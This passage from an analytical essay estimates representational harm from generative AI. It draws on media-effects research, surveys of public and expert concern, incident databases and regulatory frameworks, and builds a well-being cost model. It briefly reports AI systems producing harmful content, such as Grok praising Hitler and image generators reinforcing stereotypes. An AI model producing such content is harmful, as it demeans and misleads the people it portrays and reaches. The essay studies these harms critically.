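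The phrase may also have affected attitudes. In *After "The China Virus" Went Viral*, Darling-Hammond, Michaels and colleagues (2020) used an online implicit test of whether people more readily associate being American with white faces than with Asian ones. The average score fell from 0.44 in 2007 to 0.28 in early 2020. It began rising around 8 March, when conservative politicians and media took up the phrase, and by the end of the month the rise had reversed more than three years of decline.

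That was a week before Trump's first tweet, so his messages can't have started it. Fear of the disease was also growing throughout March, and this study has no unexposed comparison group like the counties that the film never reached. The turn was sharpest among strong conservatives, which fits an effect of conservative media, but they may also have reacted differently to the pandemic itself.

### Mohamed Salah in Liverpool

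Favourable portrayals can have effects too. The Egyptian footballer Mohamed Salah, a practising Muslim who kneels in prayer after scoring, joined Liverpool in 2017 and quickly became a star. In *Can Exposure to Celebrities Reduce Prejudice?* (2021), Ala' Alrababa'h, William Marble and colleagues compared hate crime in the Liverpool area with a weighted mix of other English areas that had followed a similar path before he arrived. Hate crime was 16 per cent lower than the mix predicted. Liverpool fans' rate of posting anti-Muslim tweets also halved relative to that of fans of other leading clubs.

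Salah came to only one area, so anything else that changed there in 2017 could have contributed. The tweets make the explanation more credible because they come from the people with the most reason to like him. But these fans had watched a real man win matches for their team, week after week, and had a stake in his success. A generated picture of an imaginary Muslim doctor has none of these advantages, and the mostly disappointing results from pictures that go against stereotypes suggest that its effect would be much smaller.

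### What carries over to generative models

Griffith's film, RTLM and Trump's messages all presented a group as a threat. They reached many people at once, and each person knew that others were watching or listening. In a theatre, for example, a racist viewer could hear how many others cheered the Klan. All three also reached places where hostility was already high. Ang found that the counties with violence after the film were more often Southern and had a history of more racial violence. He suggests that the showings helped existing racists to act together.

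Someone who asks for a picture of a doctor and gets a man learns nothing about the neighbours, and the picture arouses little emotion, so these studies give no reason to expect it to cause violence. They don't show that it is harmless in other ways, because when a stereotype reaches everyone, as television does, there is no unexposed county to use for comparison.

A company's lack of harmful intent is not enough to excuse the content its model generates. Griffith also denied any wish to offend. Advertisements for his film promised 3,000 horses and did not mention race, and most people bought tickets for the spectacle. The film was dangerous because of its content and audience, whatever he intended.

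Mass-produced propaganda is a much closer match. The racist videos that Media Matters found on TikTok in 2025 reached millions of viewers, and a propagandist with a video generator can make hundreds of versions at little cost. Realism may add to the danger. Woodrow Wilson reportedly called Griffith's invented history "terribly true", and people could as easily mistake a generated video of a crime for real footage. The worst case would be a fake video of a killing, blamed on a minority, that spreads through a town already close to a riot.

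Low production costs don't guarantee an audience, though. RTLM and Griffith had few competitors. In an interview for EconoFact, *Tracing the Impact of Early Popular Media on Racial Hate* (2023), Ang says that modern viewers have many options and that the hundredth violent film someone sees is unlikely to affect them as the first did. A thousand new racist videos may mostly compete for the same racist viewers. The greater risk may come from a system that already has a large public audience, as Grok did when it praised Hitler on X.

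### An uneven distribution of harm

*Mickey* sold more than twice as many tickets as *The Birth of a Nation* and apparently caused no violence. Even violent films don't reliably make people violent. Ang cites work by Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna, who found fewer assaults on days when popular violent films were showing, because the people most likely to commit assault were in the cinema. The physical harm from portrayals may therefore come from very few of them.

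An average would then be misleading. Suppose one portrayal in 10,000 leads to a death and the others do nothing. The average is 0.0001 deaths per portrayal, which describes neither the deadly one nor any of the rest. Researchers who picked 50 at random for a laboratory experiment would have a 99.5 per cent chance of missing the deadly one, in which case they would correctly report that the 50 they tested had no effect. Audits would also be a poor guide, because the most common stereotype may not be the most dangerous.

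Researchers don't know how rare the damaging portrayals are. Economists study *The Birth of a Nation* and RTLM because historians already suspected them of causing bloodshed, and nobody has drawn a random sample of hostile films and broadcasts to see how many were followed by violence. Such cases can show that great damage is possible, but they can't be used to estimate a rate such as one in 10,000.

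Ideally, a company or regulator would find the few dangerous cases in advance, but experts can miss them. The National Board of Censorship approved Griffith's film and cheered him when he appeared before the board. The NAACP, then a young civil rights organisation, campaigned from the start to have the film banned and warned that it damaged relations between the races wherever it played. In this case, the people the film portrayed recognised a danger that the official reviewers missed, though a fair test of their judgement would also have to count warnings of harm that never happened.

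## How the public, regulators and AI companies rank the harms

Surveys that ask people to rate several harms side by side are the most direct way to learn where representational harm ranks. Official documents and company policies show a different kind of priority, because they identify the harms that someone must act on.

### Fines for online harms in eight countries

In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (2021), Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each participant judged a random half of 66 kinds of harmful content. For dehumanising speech, for example, they imagined a Facebook post that called people from a certain country insects. They said how much they would fine the poster, how much Facebook should spend to remove the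 post ahead of other content, and how upsetting they found it on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the fine and the removal spending to get a severity score.

The choice of scale affected how far apart the harms' ratings were. Americans rated images of child exploitation as the worst content and clickbait as the mildest. On the five-point scale, the averages were 4.68 and 2.48, so the worst scored less than twice as high as the mildest. On the money scale, it scored almost 15 times as high. On the five-point scale, people who chose "extremely upsetting" for one kind of content can't give a higher rating to something much worse.

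The money scores in Jiang and colleagues' study can't show how many cases of spam are as bad as one case of child exploitation, although the researchers suggest they could. People's ideas of a large sum varied so much that the researchers rescaled each person's answers, setting the lowest to 0 and the highest to 550,000. If someone's lowest fine was $500, for spam, and their highest was $1,000, for child exploitation, rescaling changes these to 0 and 550,000 and loses the fact that one fine was twice the other. The scores therefore lack the true zero that a ratio scale needs. The survey company also removed people who entered zero for everything, some of whom may oppose fining anyone for speech.

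The survey mostly left out ordinary stereotypes, because its list came from the rules of social media platforms and a picture of a male doctor doesn't break any of them. A fine also reflects blame, so people might fine someone heavily for a deliberate insult and a company lightly for an accidental one that hurt just as much. *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) lists intent among the dimensions of severity, along with scale, urgency and vulnerability, so two people can give the same rating for different reasons.

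Countries agreed most about the worst and the mildest content. Americans and Brazilians ranked hate speech that calls for excluding a group as more severe than people elsewhere did, and Vietnamese and Indonesians ranked dehumanising speech as more severe. For 18 of the 66 kinds of content, the highest and lowest country rankings were at least 33 places apart. Each item had only about 100 ratings per country, so some of these gaps are probably noise.

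Jiang and colleagues warn against basing policy on the ratings alone. Someone who knows nothing about anorexia, for example, may see only a thin person in a picture of it. People know how much a portrayal upsets them, so a severity survey is reasonable evidence of experiential harm, but they can't observe whether the same portrayal has made a million other people slightly more prejudiced.

### Bias beside job loss and catastrophe

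Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares American adults with AI experts, using 2024 surveys. The table gives the share of each group who were extremely or very concerned about four problems.

| Problem | US public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Job losses | 56% | 25% |
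| Bias | 55% | 55% |

The public worried about bias and job losses almost equally, while experts worried far more about bias than about job losses. Among experts, women were much more concerned about bias than men were, but most differences between men and women in the general public were minimal. The public may now worry more about job losses than about bias. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, based on a June 2026 survey, reports that worry about job loss is rising.

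Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and psychology, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. "Bias and discrimination" came tenth and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything, came 13th. Most of the concerns in the middle scored too close together for their exact order to mean much.

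A much larger survey also found that people worried more about familiar problems than about an AI catastrophe. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 for Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, and found that 64 per cent were worried about job losses. A rogue AI destroying civilisation ranked last of 20 harms, at 27 per cent, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", a lower threshold than Pew's, so the two surveys' percentages are not directly comparable.

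These polls don't isolate representational harm. Clearer Thinking explained bias with the example of software that estimates for judges how likely someone is to reoffend, which is closer to allocative harm. One Black expert interviewed by Pew described a clear case of representational harm. The expert had asked an image generator for a Black family sitting around a table, and everyone in the pictures was biracial. In a poll, someone troubled by those pictures and someone troubled by unfair prison sentences would both count as worried about bias.

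The most ambitious ranking by specialists has the same problem, because its list of risks, taken from the MIT AI Risk Repository, has a single category for unequal treatment and demeaning portrayals. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts rated 24 risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) over the next five years.

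The experts ranked discrimination below the five most severe risks, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Those five had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means little. But the experts gave every one of the 24 risks, including discrimination, at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions.

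That figure depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. An expert could therefore rate discrimination as catastrophic without expecting it to kill anyone. Saeri and colleagues admit that these thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Each expert also rated only the risks they knew about, so the group that scored discrimination differed from the group that scored weapons. The results show what specialists fear, but they don't measure stereotypes and deaths on a common scale.

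### Whether fear of extinction displaces concern about bias

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that are already happening. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim on 10,800 people. The samples were American, except for half of the second, which was British. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

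The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which included bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that such headlines do not greatly distract people from immediate harms, at least when people read a few in one sitting.

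The third experiment also shows that severity ratings reveal little about how much worse one harm is than another. When asked how significant each outcome would be if it happened, participants gave existential and immediate risks roughly equal scores. Few people can believe that the end of humanity would matter only as much as biased software. A ten-point scale is too narrow to express the difference, and many participants may have used the top few numbers for anything they thought serious.

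Hoes and Gilardi measured individual opinions, so their experiments can't show whether warnings of extinction affect budgets. A regulator with ten investigators could care deeply about bias and still move five to work on biological weapons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions another version of the argument, in which talk of extinction creates hype and investment that draw attention away from current harms. It suggests that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then led to more talk of extinction.

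### Counts of reported incidents

Incident databases record what has already gone wrong, so they don't depend on forecasts. In *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues classified the harms in 499 generative AI incidents from two public databases. One incident could involve several harms.

| Type of harm | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Impersonation or identity theft | 108 |
| Political manipulation or interference | 95 |
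| Toxic content | 48 |
| Sexualisation | 46 |
| Stereotyping | 12 |
| Loss of life | 5 |

Stereotyping appears in only 2.4 per cent of the incidents, although audits find it in a large share of outputs. The databases depend on public reports, and journalists mostly cover unusual events. Google's AI-generated pictures of Black Nazi soldiers made the news because they were new and absurd. Yet another picture of a male doctor is not news, and the person who asked for it may not notice anything wrong. A politician targeted by a deepfake, by contrast, has a press office that can draw attention to it.

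The comparison is even less reliable because each incident counts once, whatever its scale. A database might record a model's whole pattern of stereotyping as one incident, even if it reached 50 million people, and a fraud against one company as another. The 12 incidents with stereotyping outnumber the five with a loss of life, but that doesn't mean stereotyping does more harm. Counts also leave out catastrophes that haven't happened. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose, explicitly excludes harms that people only feared. That rule is sensible for a record of incidents, but it gives human extinction a count of zero however likely it is.

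Readers also can't always find a separate figure for representational harms. *Whose Risks Count?* uses the MIT category that combines unequal treatment with stereotyped or demeaning representation. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, likewise defines discrimination as unequal treatment that leads to unfair outcomes and unfair representation. A company that checks its hiring software but not its advertising images could therefore appear to have dealt with both kinds of harm.

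### Three official lists

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024 to help organisations manage 12 risks. One is "harmful bias or homogenization", and NIST mentions representational harms by name. Its examples include image generators that show too few women and members of racial minorities when asked for doctors, lawyers and judges. Chemical and biological weapons come first only because the list is alphabetical. NIST leaves each organisation to decide which risks matter most to it.

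European officials did have to choose. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and a code of practice sets out how to meet them. The first draft of the code, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider. The final version of July 2025 names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

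- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, and the code gives non-discrimination as an example of where they might find them.

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, old image generator can stereotype people as thoroughly as a new one. The drafters could therefore have demoted discrimination without thinking it mild. Other parts of the Act cover AI used in hiring and lending, but they mainly concern allocative harm, so neither they nor the systemic-risk rules cover a stereotyped picture with no link to a decision.

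The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned from a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, followed a similar course. Its first full edition, in January 2025, had a section on bias alongside sections on unreliable systems and loss of control. The second, in February 2026, dropped the separate section on bias and concentrated on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it too selected risks for their novelty as much as their severity.

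### Company thresholds and bias scores

The leading AI companies have written frameworks that link dangerous capabilities to particular precautions. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any category needs safeguards before release. OpenAI said it would halt development if a model were on course for the "Critical" threshold and the company had not yet worked out adequate safeguards.

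OpenAI also said it chose the categories by requiring that a risk be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. By "severe" it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Stereotyped portraits of doctors already exist, so they meet the first criterion, but they fail most of the others. Television showed male doctors long before AI did, any damage is gradual, and the company can change the pictures in its next update. Some of these criteria are unrelated to how much harm a portrayal does. In the same version of the framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which it said it would handle through its usage policies and other measures.

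Bias has no comparable threshold. Companies report it in system cards, which they publish with new models, often only as a score on the BBQ benchmark. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 gave BBQ results in this way, and neither the card nor the framework set a score that would delay a release. If a new model did worse on BBQ than the last one, the company would have to explain the score but would not have broken any commitment.

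This difference is partly reasonable. A threshold needs a level at which harm becomes likely, and biologists can at least describe the help that a novice would need to make a pathogen. Nobody can say what share of male doctors in generated pictures would make harm likely. But a company could still set a modest threshold for its own conduct without knowing the total harm. For example, it could refuse to release a model that inserts slurs into neutral stories more than once in a million attempts.

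### The dispute over which portrayals are harmful

Many official lists treat models that repeat old stereotypes as the main problem. The US government took a different view in July 2025, when President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The practices it objects to include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Its examples include a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers.

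On the same day, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its main AI risk management framework. NIST had treated a shortage of women and minorities in pictures of judges as a sign of harmful bias. A developer that corrected the shortage by telling its model to vary people's race and sex might now be doing what the order condemns.

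Despite their different language, both positions hold that a false or slanted portrayal of people is a serious fault. The order would make little sense if portrayals were harmless. The two sides disagree about which portrayals are slanted, and no severity scale can settle that. If one official rates pictures of Black Vikings 9 and pictures of male surgeons 2, and another does the reverse, both kinds of picture average 5.5, which reflects neither official's view.

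Ordinary Americans seem less divided. In the Clearer Thinking survey, conservatives were slightly less worried about bias and discrimination (*r* = −0.16), but political views accounted for under 3 per cent of the variation in answers. A separate item on ideological bias, which used the pictures of Black Founding Fathers as an example, ranked eighth, and concern about it had no notable link with political views.

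### Severity and the power to prevent harm

An institution might rank a harm low because it thinks the harm is mild or because it can do little about it. A publisher of children's books, for example, can't prevent a biological attack but can easily check its illustrations for stereotypes, so it would be right to rank representational harm first even if it thought biological weapons were far worse.

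An institution that can act on two risks needs to know how much harm each extra pound or hour spent on them would prevent. Suppose one risk has an expected harm of 1,000 units and the other has 10. If a year's work would reduce the larger risk by 0.1 per cent or the smaller by half, it would prevent one unit of harm from the larger or five from the smaller. If the same work could reduce the larger risk by 1 per cent, it would prevent ten units, more than the five from working on the smaller. Severity ratings measure neither the expected harm in common units nor how much the work would reduce it.

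Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts which precautions would work. They point out that a moderate risk with an easy remedy may deserve attention before a catastrophic one that nobody knows how to reduce. Their survey provides some indirect evidence, because the experts also rated each risk on the assumption that governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective steps. Under that assumption, average severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for each of the 24 risks, and the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from about 22 to 12 per cent. But each expert had to imagine what those steps would be, and risks with higher initial ratings had more room to fall.

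The experts gave governments and the developers of general-purpose models most of the responsibility for nearly all the risks. OpenAI and the European Commission therefore have to divide their staff between representational harms and bioweapons, while a children's publisher can leave bioweapons to others.

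## Combining the evidence into an estimate

A total in common units, which severity ratings can't provide, requires four quantities: how often people see a model's outputs, what share of those outputs stereotype someone, how much one such output affects people, and how bad that effect is. Multiplying them gives the total harm from what people saw. The estimate should then leave out the harm from stereotypes that the same people would have seen anyway, in stock photographs for example. As a formula:

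*H* = *N* × (*s* − *s*₀) × *e* × *v*

*H* is the extra harm, and *N* is the number of exposures. *s* is the share of outputs that stereotype, and *s*₀ is the stereotyped share of the pictures people would have seen without the model. *e* is the effect of one stereotyped exposure, and *v* is the value of one unit of that effect. Audits provide evidence about *s*, while experiments and media research provide evidence about *e*. Economists have standard prices for some kinds of effect, which can be used for *v*. Only the companies know *N* with any precision.

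### Counting the extra pictures

Suppose that 100 million people use an image generator for a year and see pictures of people at work.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | Assumed |
| Pictures of workers each user sees in a year | 50 | Assumed |
| Share that fit a gender stereotype | 80% | Assumed, with audits as a rough guide |
| Share that would have fitted one anyway | 60% | Assumed |

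The users see 5 billion pictures, of which 4 billion fit a stereotype. They would have seen 3 billion stereotyped pictures anyway, so the generator adds 1 billion, or ten per user.

The 80 per cent is close to what AlDahoul and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion XL, which showed men in 90 per cent of its pictures for half the professions they tested. The 60 per cent is more of a guess, but it matters just as much. If stock photographs and image searches were as stereotyped as the generator, there would be no extra harm, and if they were more stereotyped, the generator would be reducing harm.

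The formula also assumes that people would have seen the same number of pictures without the generator, but some would have left their slides and posts without any. If users would have seen only half as many pictures of workers, they would have seen 1.5 billion stereotyped ones, and the generator would be adding 2.5 billion.

### Distress in well-being years

Annoyance at a picture can be measured in well-being-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Shorter effects count in proportion, so a drop of one point for six months is half a WELLBY. This unit fits better than the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which health economists often use and which is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Annoyance isn't an illness, so it has no agreed weight in DALYs. In *Wellbeing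 guidance for appraisal supplementary Green Book guidance*, HM Treasury tells British officials to value a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics values it at £15,920 in 2024 prices.

This estimate assumes that half the users are women and that each extra stereotyped picture lowers a woman's well-being by one point for one minute. The women see 500 million of these pictures, so their well-being is one point lower for a total of 500 million minutes, or about 951 years. That is a loss of 951 WELLBYs, valued at about £15 million. For each woman, it amounts to ten minutes of mild annoyance in the year, valued at about 30 pence.

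The one-point figure is loosely based on the first survey of felt harm by Wang and colleagues, in which women rated stereotype-reinforcing errors 1.06 points worse than neutral ones on a scale from 0 to 9. The one-minute duration is a guess, because the researchers didn't measure how long the feeling lasted. One point may be too high. The alternative to a picture of a male doctor is often a picture of a female doctor rather than a neutral one, and women rated errors that reinforced a stereotype only 0.73 points worse than errors that violated one. In the larger survey, that gap was 0.25 points. For comparison, a study that HM Treasury uses as an example found that flooding inside the home lowered people's life satisfaction by about 0.27 points.

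The calculation also uses the unit loosely, because life satisfaction is a judgement about life as a whole, which a minute's irritation is unlikely to change. The guidance recommends no standard way to put a price on passing feelings, and it expresses "almost no confidence" in very small trials of fairly trivial changes that rely on error-prone measures. The £15 million is therefore a rough guide to scale, and a British official could not properly use it in a cost-benefit analysis.

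### Shifts in belief

We can estimate pragmatic harm by assuming that each extra picture strengthens the viewer's stereotypes about women and work by 0.001 standard deviations. The experiments were too small to rule out an effect of this size, but the true effect could also be zero.

The harm depends on how long the shift lasts. In the chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues, a change in opinion shrank by about 16 per cent a week. At that rate, the total effect of one picture equals its initial effect sustained for 1 + 0.84 + 0.84² + … = 6.25 weeks. If we assume instead that it shrinks by 16 per cent a year, the total equals the initial effect sustained for 6.25 years, or 52 times as long.

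A belief also has to hurt someone before we count it as a harm. We assume that if everyone's stereotypes about women and work were one standard deviation stronger for a year, women's average life satisfaction would be 0.02 points lower. Since women are about half the population, each person's stronger stereotypes would then reduce total wellbeing by 0.01 WELLBYs a year.

| | Fades 16% a week | Fades 16% a year |
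|---|---|---|
| Immediate shift from 1 billion pictures, added up over viewers | 1 million standard deviations | 1 million standard deviations |
| Multiplied by how long it lasts | 120,000 standard-deviation years | 6.25 million standard-deviation years |
| Multiplied by 0.01 WELLBYs | 1,200 WELLBYs | 62,500 WELLBYs |
| Value | £19 million | £1 billion |

The harm from changed beliefs is about as large as the harm from distress if the changes fade quickly, and more than 60 times as large if they fade slowly.

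Evidence from television suggests that the £1 billion estimate, which assumes slow fading, is too high. If each picture's effect faded by 16 per cent a year, seeing ten extra pictures a year for decades would strengthen people's stereotypes by about 0.06 standard deviations. That is nearly a third of the difference associated with heavier television viewing. The £1 billion estimate is therefore more useful as an upper limit under these assumptions than as a realistic alternative.

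### What goes wrong with court awards

Multiplying the lowest ordinary Vento award for injury to feelings, £1,300, by 100 million viewers gives £130 billion, more than 8,000 times the estimate for distress.

Converting the award into well-being units shows why the £130 billion figure is mistaken. At £15,920 per WELLBY, £1,300 is equivalent to a one-point drop in life satisfaction lasting 30 days. The award may be fair compensation for a worker who has proved discrimination, but the £130 billion figure assumes that seeing ten pictures has this effect on every viewer, men included.

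The UK Supreme Court refused to multiply in this way in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). Richard Lloyd had tried to sue Google on behalf of about 4 million iPhone users whose browsing it had allegedly tracked in secret. He suggested £750 for each of them, or about £3 billion. The court held unanimously that the claim couldn't succeed, because the law required proof of what Google had done with each person's data and of the financial loss or distress that person had suffered. But it accepted that one case could establish for everyone whether Google had broken the law, and that individuals could then claim compensation.

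Illinois tried the opposite rule and gave it up. Its biometric privacy law allows $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. In a case against the hamburger chain White Castle, the state's Supreme Court decided that every scan of a worker's finger without proper consent was a new violation. White Castle argued that it could owe $17 billion. The case settled for $968 per worker, or about $10 million in total, according to *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Limiting Damages Applies Retroactively* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). In 2024 the legislature limited workers to one award each for repeated scans of the same kind, and in 2026 a federal appeals court applied that limit to pending cases.

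Three dissenting judges in the White Castle case pointed out that later scans took no new information from the worker, who therefore lost no further control over their information. This argument applies only partly to pictures, because a tenth picture of a male doctor gives a viewer almost no new information but may be the one that finally annoys her.

### Legal factors as weights

Law is a better guide to which portrayals are worse than to how much harm each one does. The factors that the European Court of Human Rights uses to judge negative stereotypes can be used to rank portrayals. They help the court decide whether stereotyping could affect a group's sense of identity and its members' "feelings of self-worth and self-confidence", a test quoted in Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Minority Vilification*.

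Weights based on these factors should leave out reach, because *N* already counts it. On the other factors, an unrequested story that fills a Roma family's life with theft and slurs is more serious than an answer about the Nazi genocides that omits Roma, and that answer is more serious than a picture of a male doctor. This ranking doesn't measure the size of the differences. Suppose the weights are 100, 10 and 1, and a company's products generate the following in a year.

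| Output | Number (assumed) | Weight (assumed) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story full of slurs | 100,000 | 100 | 10 million |
| Answer that omits Roma | 1 million | 10 | 10 million |
| Extra stereotyped picture of a worker | 1 billion | 1 | 1 billion |

The pictures still have by far the largest total. The stories would have a larger one only if one story were more than 10,000 times as serious as one picture. Someone could reasonably hold that view, since most people who see a picture of a male doctor notice nothing, while nearly any Roma reader would find the story insulting.

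*SHARP* (2026), a framework for scoring language models, separates this sort of judgement from measurement. It rates each answer from 0 to 1 on four kinds of harm and averages the ratings across prompts. Policymakers then choose a weight for each kind. People who reject those weights can apply their own to the same measurements.

The weighted totals come closer than WELLBYs to measuring injury to a group's standing. But nobody can add the two together, because the weighted totals use one picture of a male doctor as their unit.

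### A small chance of violence

None of the estimates so far includes deaths. If we assume that a victim loses 40 years of life at a satisfaction of 7 out of 10, and that death counts as 0, each death is a loss of 280 WELLBYs. For comparison, the distress and the fast-fading shift in belief together come to 2,150 WELLBYs, or about £34 million.

The result depends almost entirely on the size of the worst case. *The Birth of a Nation* apparently set off a handful of lynchings and riots in towns soon after it arrived. If we assume the company's products have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to five deaths, the expected loss is 1.4 WELLBYs a year, which hardly changes the total. If they instead have the same chance of causing a tenth of the deaths in a massacre of 500,000 people, the expected loss is 50 deaths a year, or 14,000 WELLBYs, and the total becomes seven and a half times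 as large. A tenth is roughly the share of the violence in Rwanda that Yanagizawa-Drott attributes to RTLM.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and the natural experiments don't provide a better one. The risk also comes from hateful propaganda and fake videos rather than pictures of doctors. A company should therefore count these deaths when deciding how much to spend on stopping users from making propaganda, but not when deciding whether to vary the doctors in its images.

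A single total also doesn't show whether the harm is spread across many events or concentrated in a few severe ones. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, adapt the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality, to cover the severity and frequency of AI harms together. In an incident database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they found the strongest concentration in harms to the environment, infrastructure, property, people's bodies and democracy. A regulator could use a measure like this alongside the total to see when a few cases account for most of the harm, though it would also miss harms that people don't report.

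### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out deaths. All the ranges are assumed.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range tried | Total in WELLBYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of workers per user | 50 | 10 to 200 | 430 to 8,600 |
| Extra share that fit a stereotype | 20 points | 5 to 40 points | 540 to 4,300 |
| Length of distress | 1 minute | 6 seconds to 10 minutes | 1,300 to 10,700 |
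| Shift in belief per picture | 0.001 | 0 to 0.005 | 950 to 7,000 |
| Yearly harm from a shift of one standard deviation | 0.01 WELLBYs | 0 to 0.05 WELLBYs | 950 to 7,000 |
| Fading of beliefs | 16% a week | 16% a week to 16% a year | 2,150 to 63,500 |

If the pictures change beliefs at all, the estimate depends most on how quickly that change fades. Over these ranges, the share of stereotyped pictures affects it least, though auditors have measured that share far more often than any other input. Following viewers for a year and testing how they treat women would therefore narrow the estimate more than another audit would.

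At the low end, distress lasts six seconds and beliefs don't change, which gives 95 WELLBYs, or £1.5 million (1.5 pence per user per year). At the high end, beliefs fade slowly and everything else keeps its starting value, which gives about £1 billion (£10 per user per year). Some more extreme combinations imply effects that are implausibly large compared with television's. For example, a shift of 0.005 per picture with slow fading would eventually strengthen stereotypes by about 0.3 standard deviations, more than the difference between heavier and lighter television viewers.

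The limit with the least support is the one on how much a stereotyped belief harms other people, because no study in this area has measured that harm in units of well-being. If the effect fades slowly, increasing the assumed harm to 0.05 WELLBYs would raise the total to about £5 billion. If the generator only replaces equally stereotyped pictures, the correct estimate is still zero.

Better data may come from Britain, where the regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act. In Ofcom's *Evaluating the Wellbeing Impacts of the Online Safety Act*, the consultancy State of Life advises monitoring well-being before, during and after the law takes effect, but warns that cause and effect may be difficult to establish even then.

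### Deciding without a total

A company may not need to know the total harm to decide whether to reduce it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) recommends that regulators quantify what they can, acknowledge what they can't, and use break-even analysis to work out how large the unmeasured benefit would have to be to justify the cost.

The US Department of Justice did this for wheelchair users in *Additional benefits of water closet clearance standards* (2010). It wanted single-user toilet rooms to have enough space for people to move sideways from a wheelchair onto the toilet. In rooms with doors that open outwards, the costs were $32.6 million a year higher than the benefits the department could put a price on. Disabled people would use the improved rooms 677 million times a year, so the rule would break even if they valued safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at just under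 5 cents a visit. The department was confident that they valued these things more highly. For rooms with doors that open inwards, which fewer people would use, the break-even value was about $2.20 a visit, and the department thought people probably valued these things at more than that too.

Officials have also applied the method to online harm. The *Online Safety Act* impact assessment from Britain's technology department (DSIT) estimates that the law must prevent 1.3 per cent of online harms to offset its cost.

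Suppose removing the billion extra stereotyped pictures, without creating new absurdities such as Black Nazi soldiers, would cost £5 million a year. The change would break even if avoiding each picture were worth half a penny. It would be worth making on the starting estimate of £34 million, or 3.4 pence a picture, but not on the lowest estimate of 0.15 pence a picture.

### The wrong itself

All of these sums count only effects, so they miss wrongs that have none. If a chatbot calls a Roma man a thief, nobody else sees it, and he laughs it off, the formula gives a harm of zero, though many people would say he has still been wronged.

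Bayefsky, in *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*, objects to putting a price on dignity. One problem is that dignity comes bundled with other goods. The 5 cents for the toilet rooms also covers safety and independence, so it can't be the price of avoiding humiliation. The deeper objection is that a price, however high, is the wrong kind of value. Bayefsky calls this "mismeasurement" and compares it to putting a dollar value on the risk of one's child dying. Courts award money for deaths and injuries, but Bayefsky replies that damages have other purposes, such as deterring future offenders.

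Bayefsky would still let officials weigh dignity against a cost, as long as they don't claim the two are equivalent. An agency that decides a protection is too expensive can then admit that it has given up something valuable that money can't replace.

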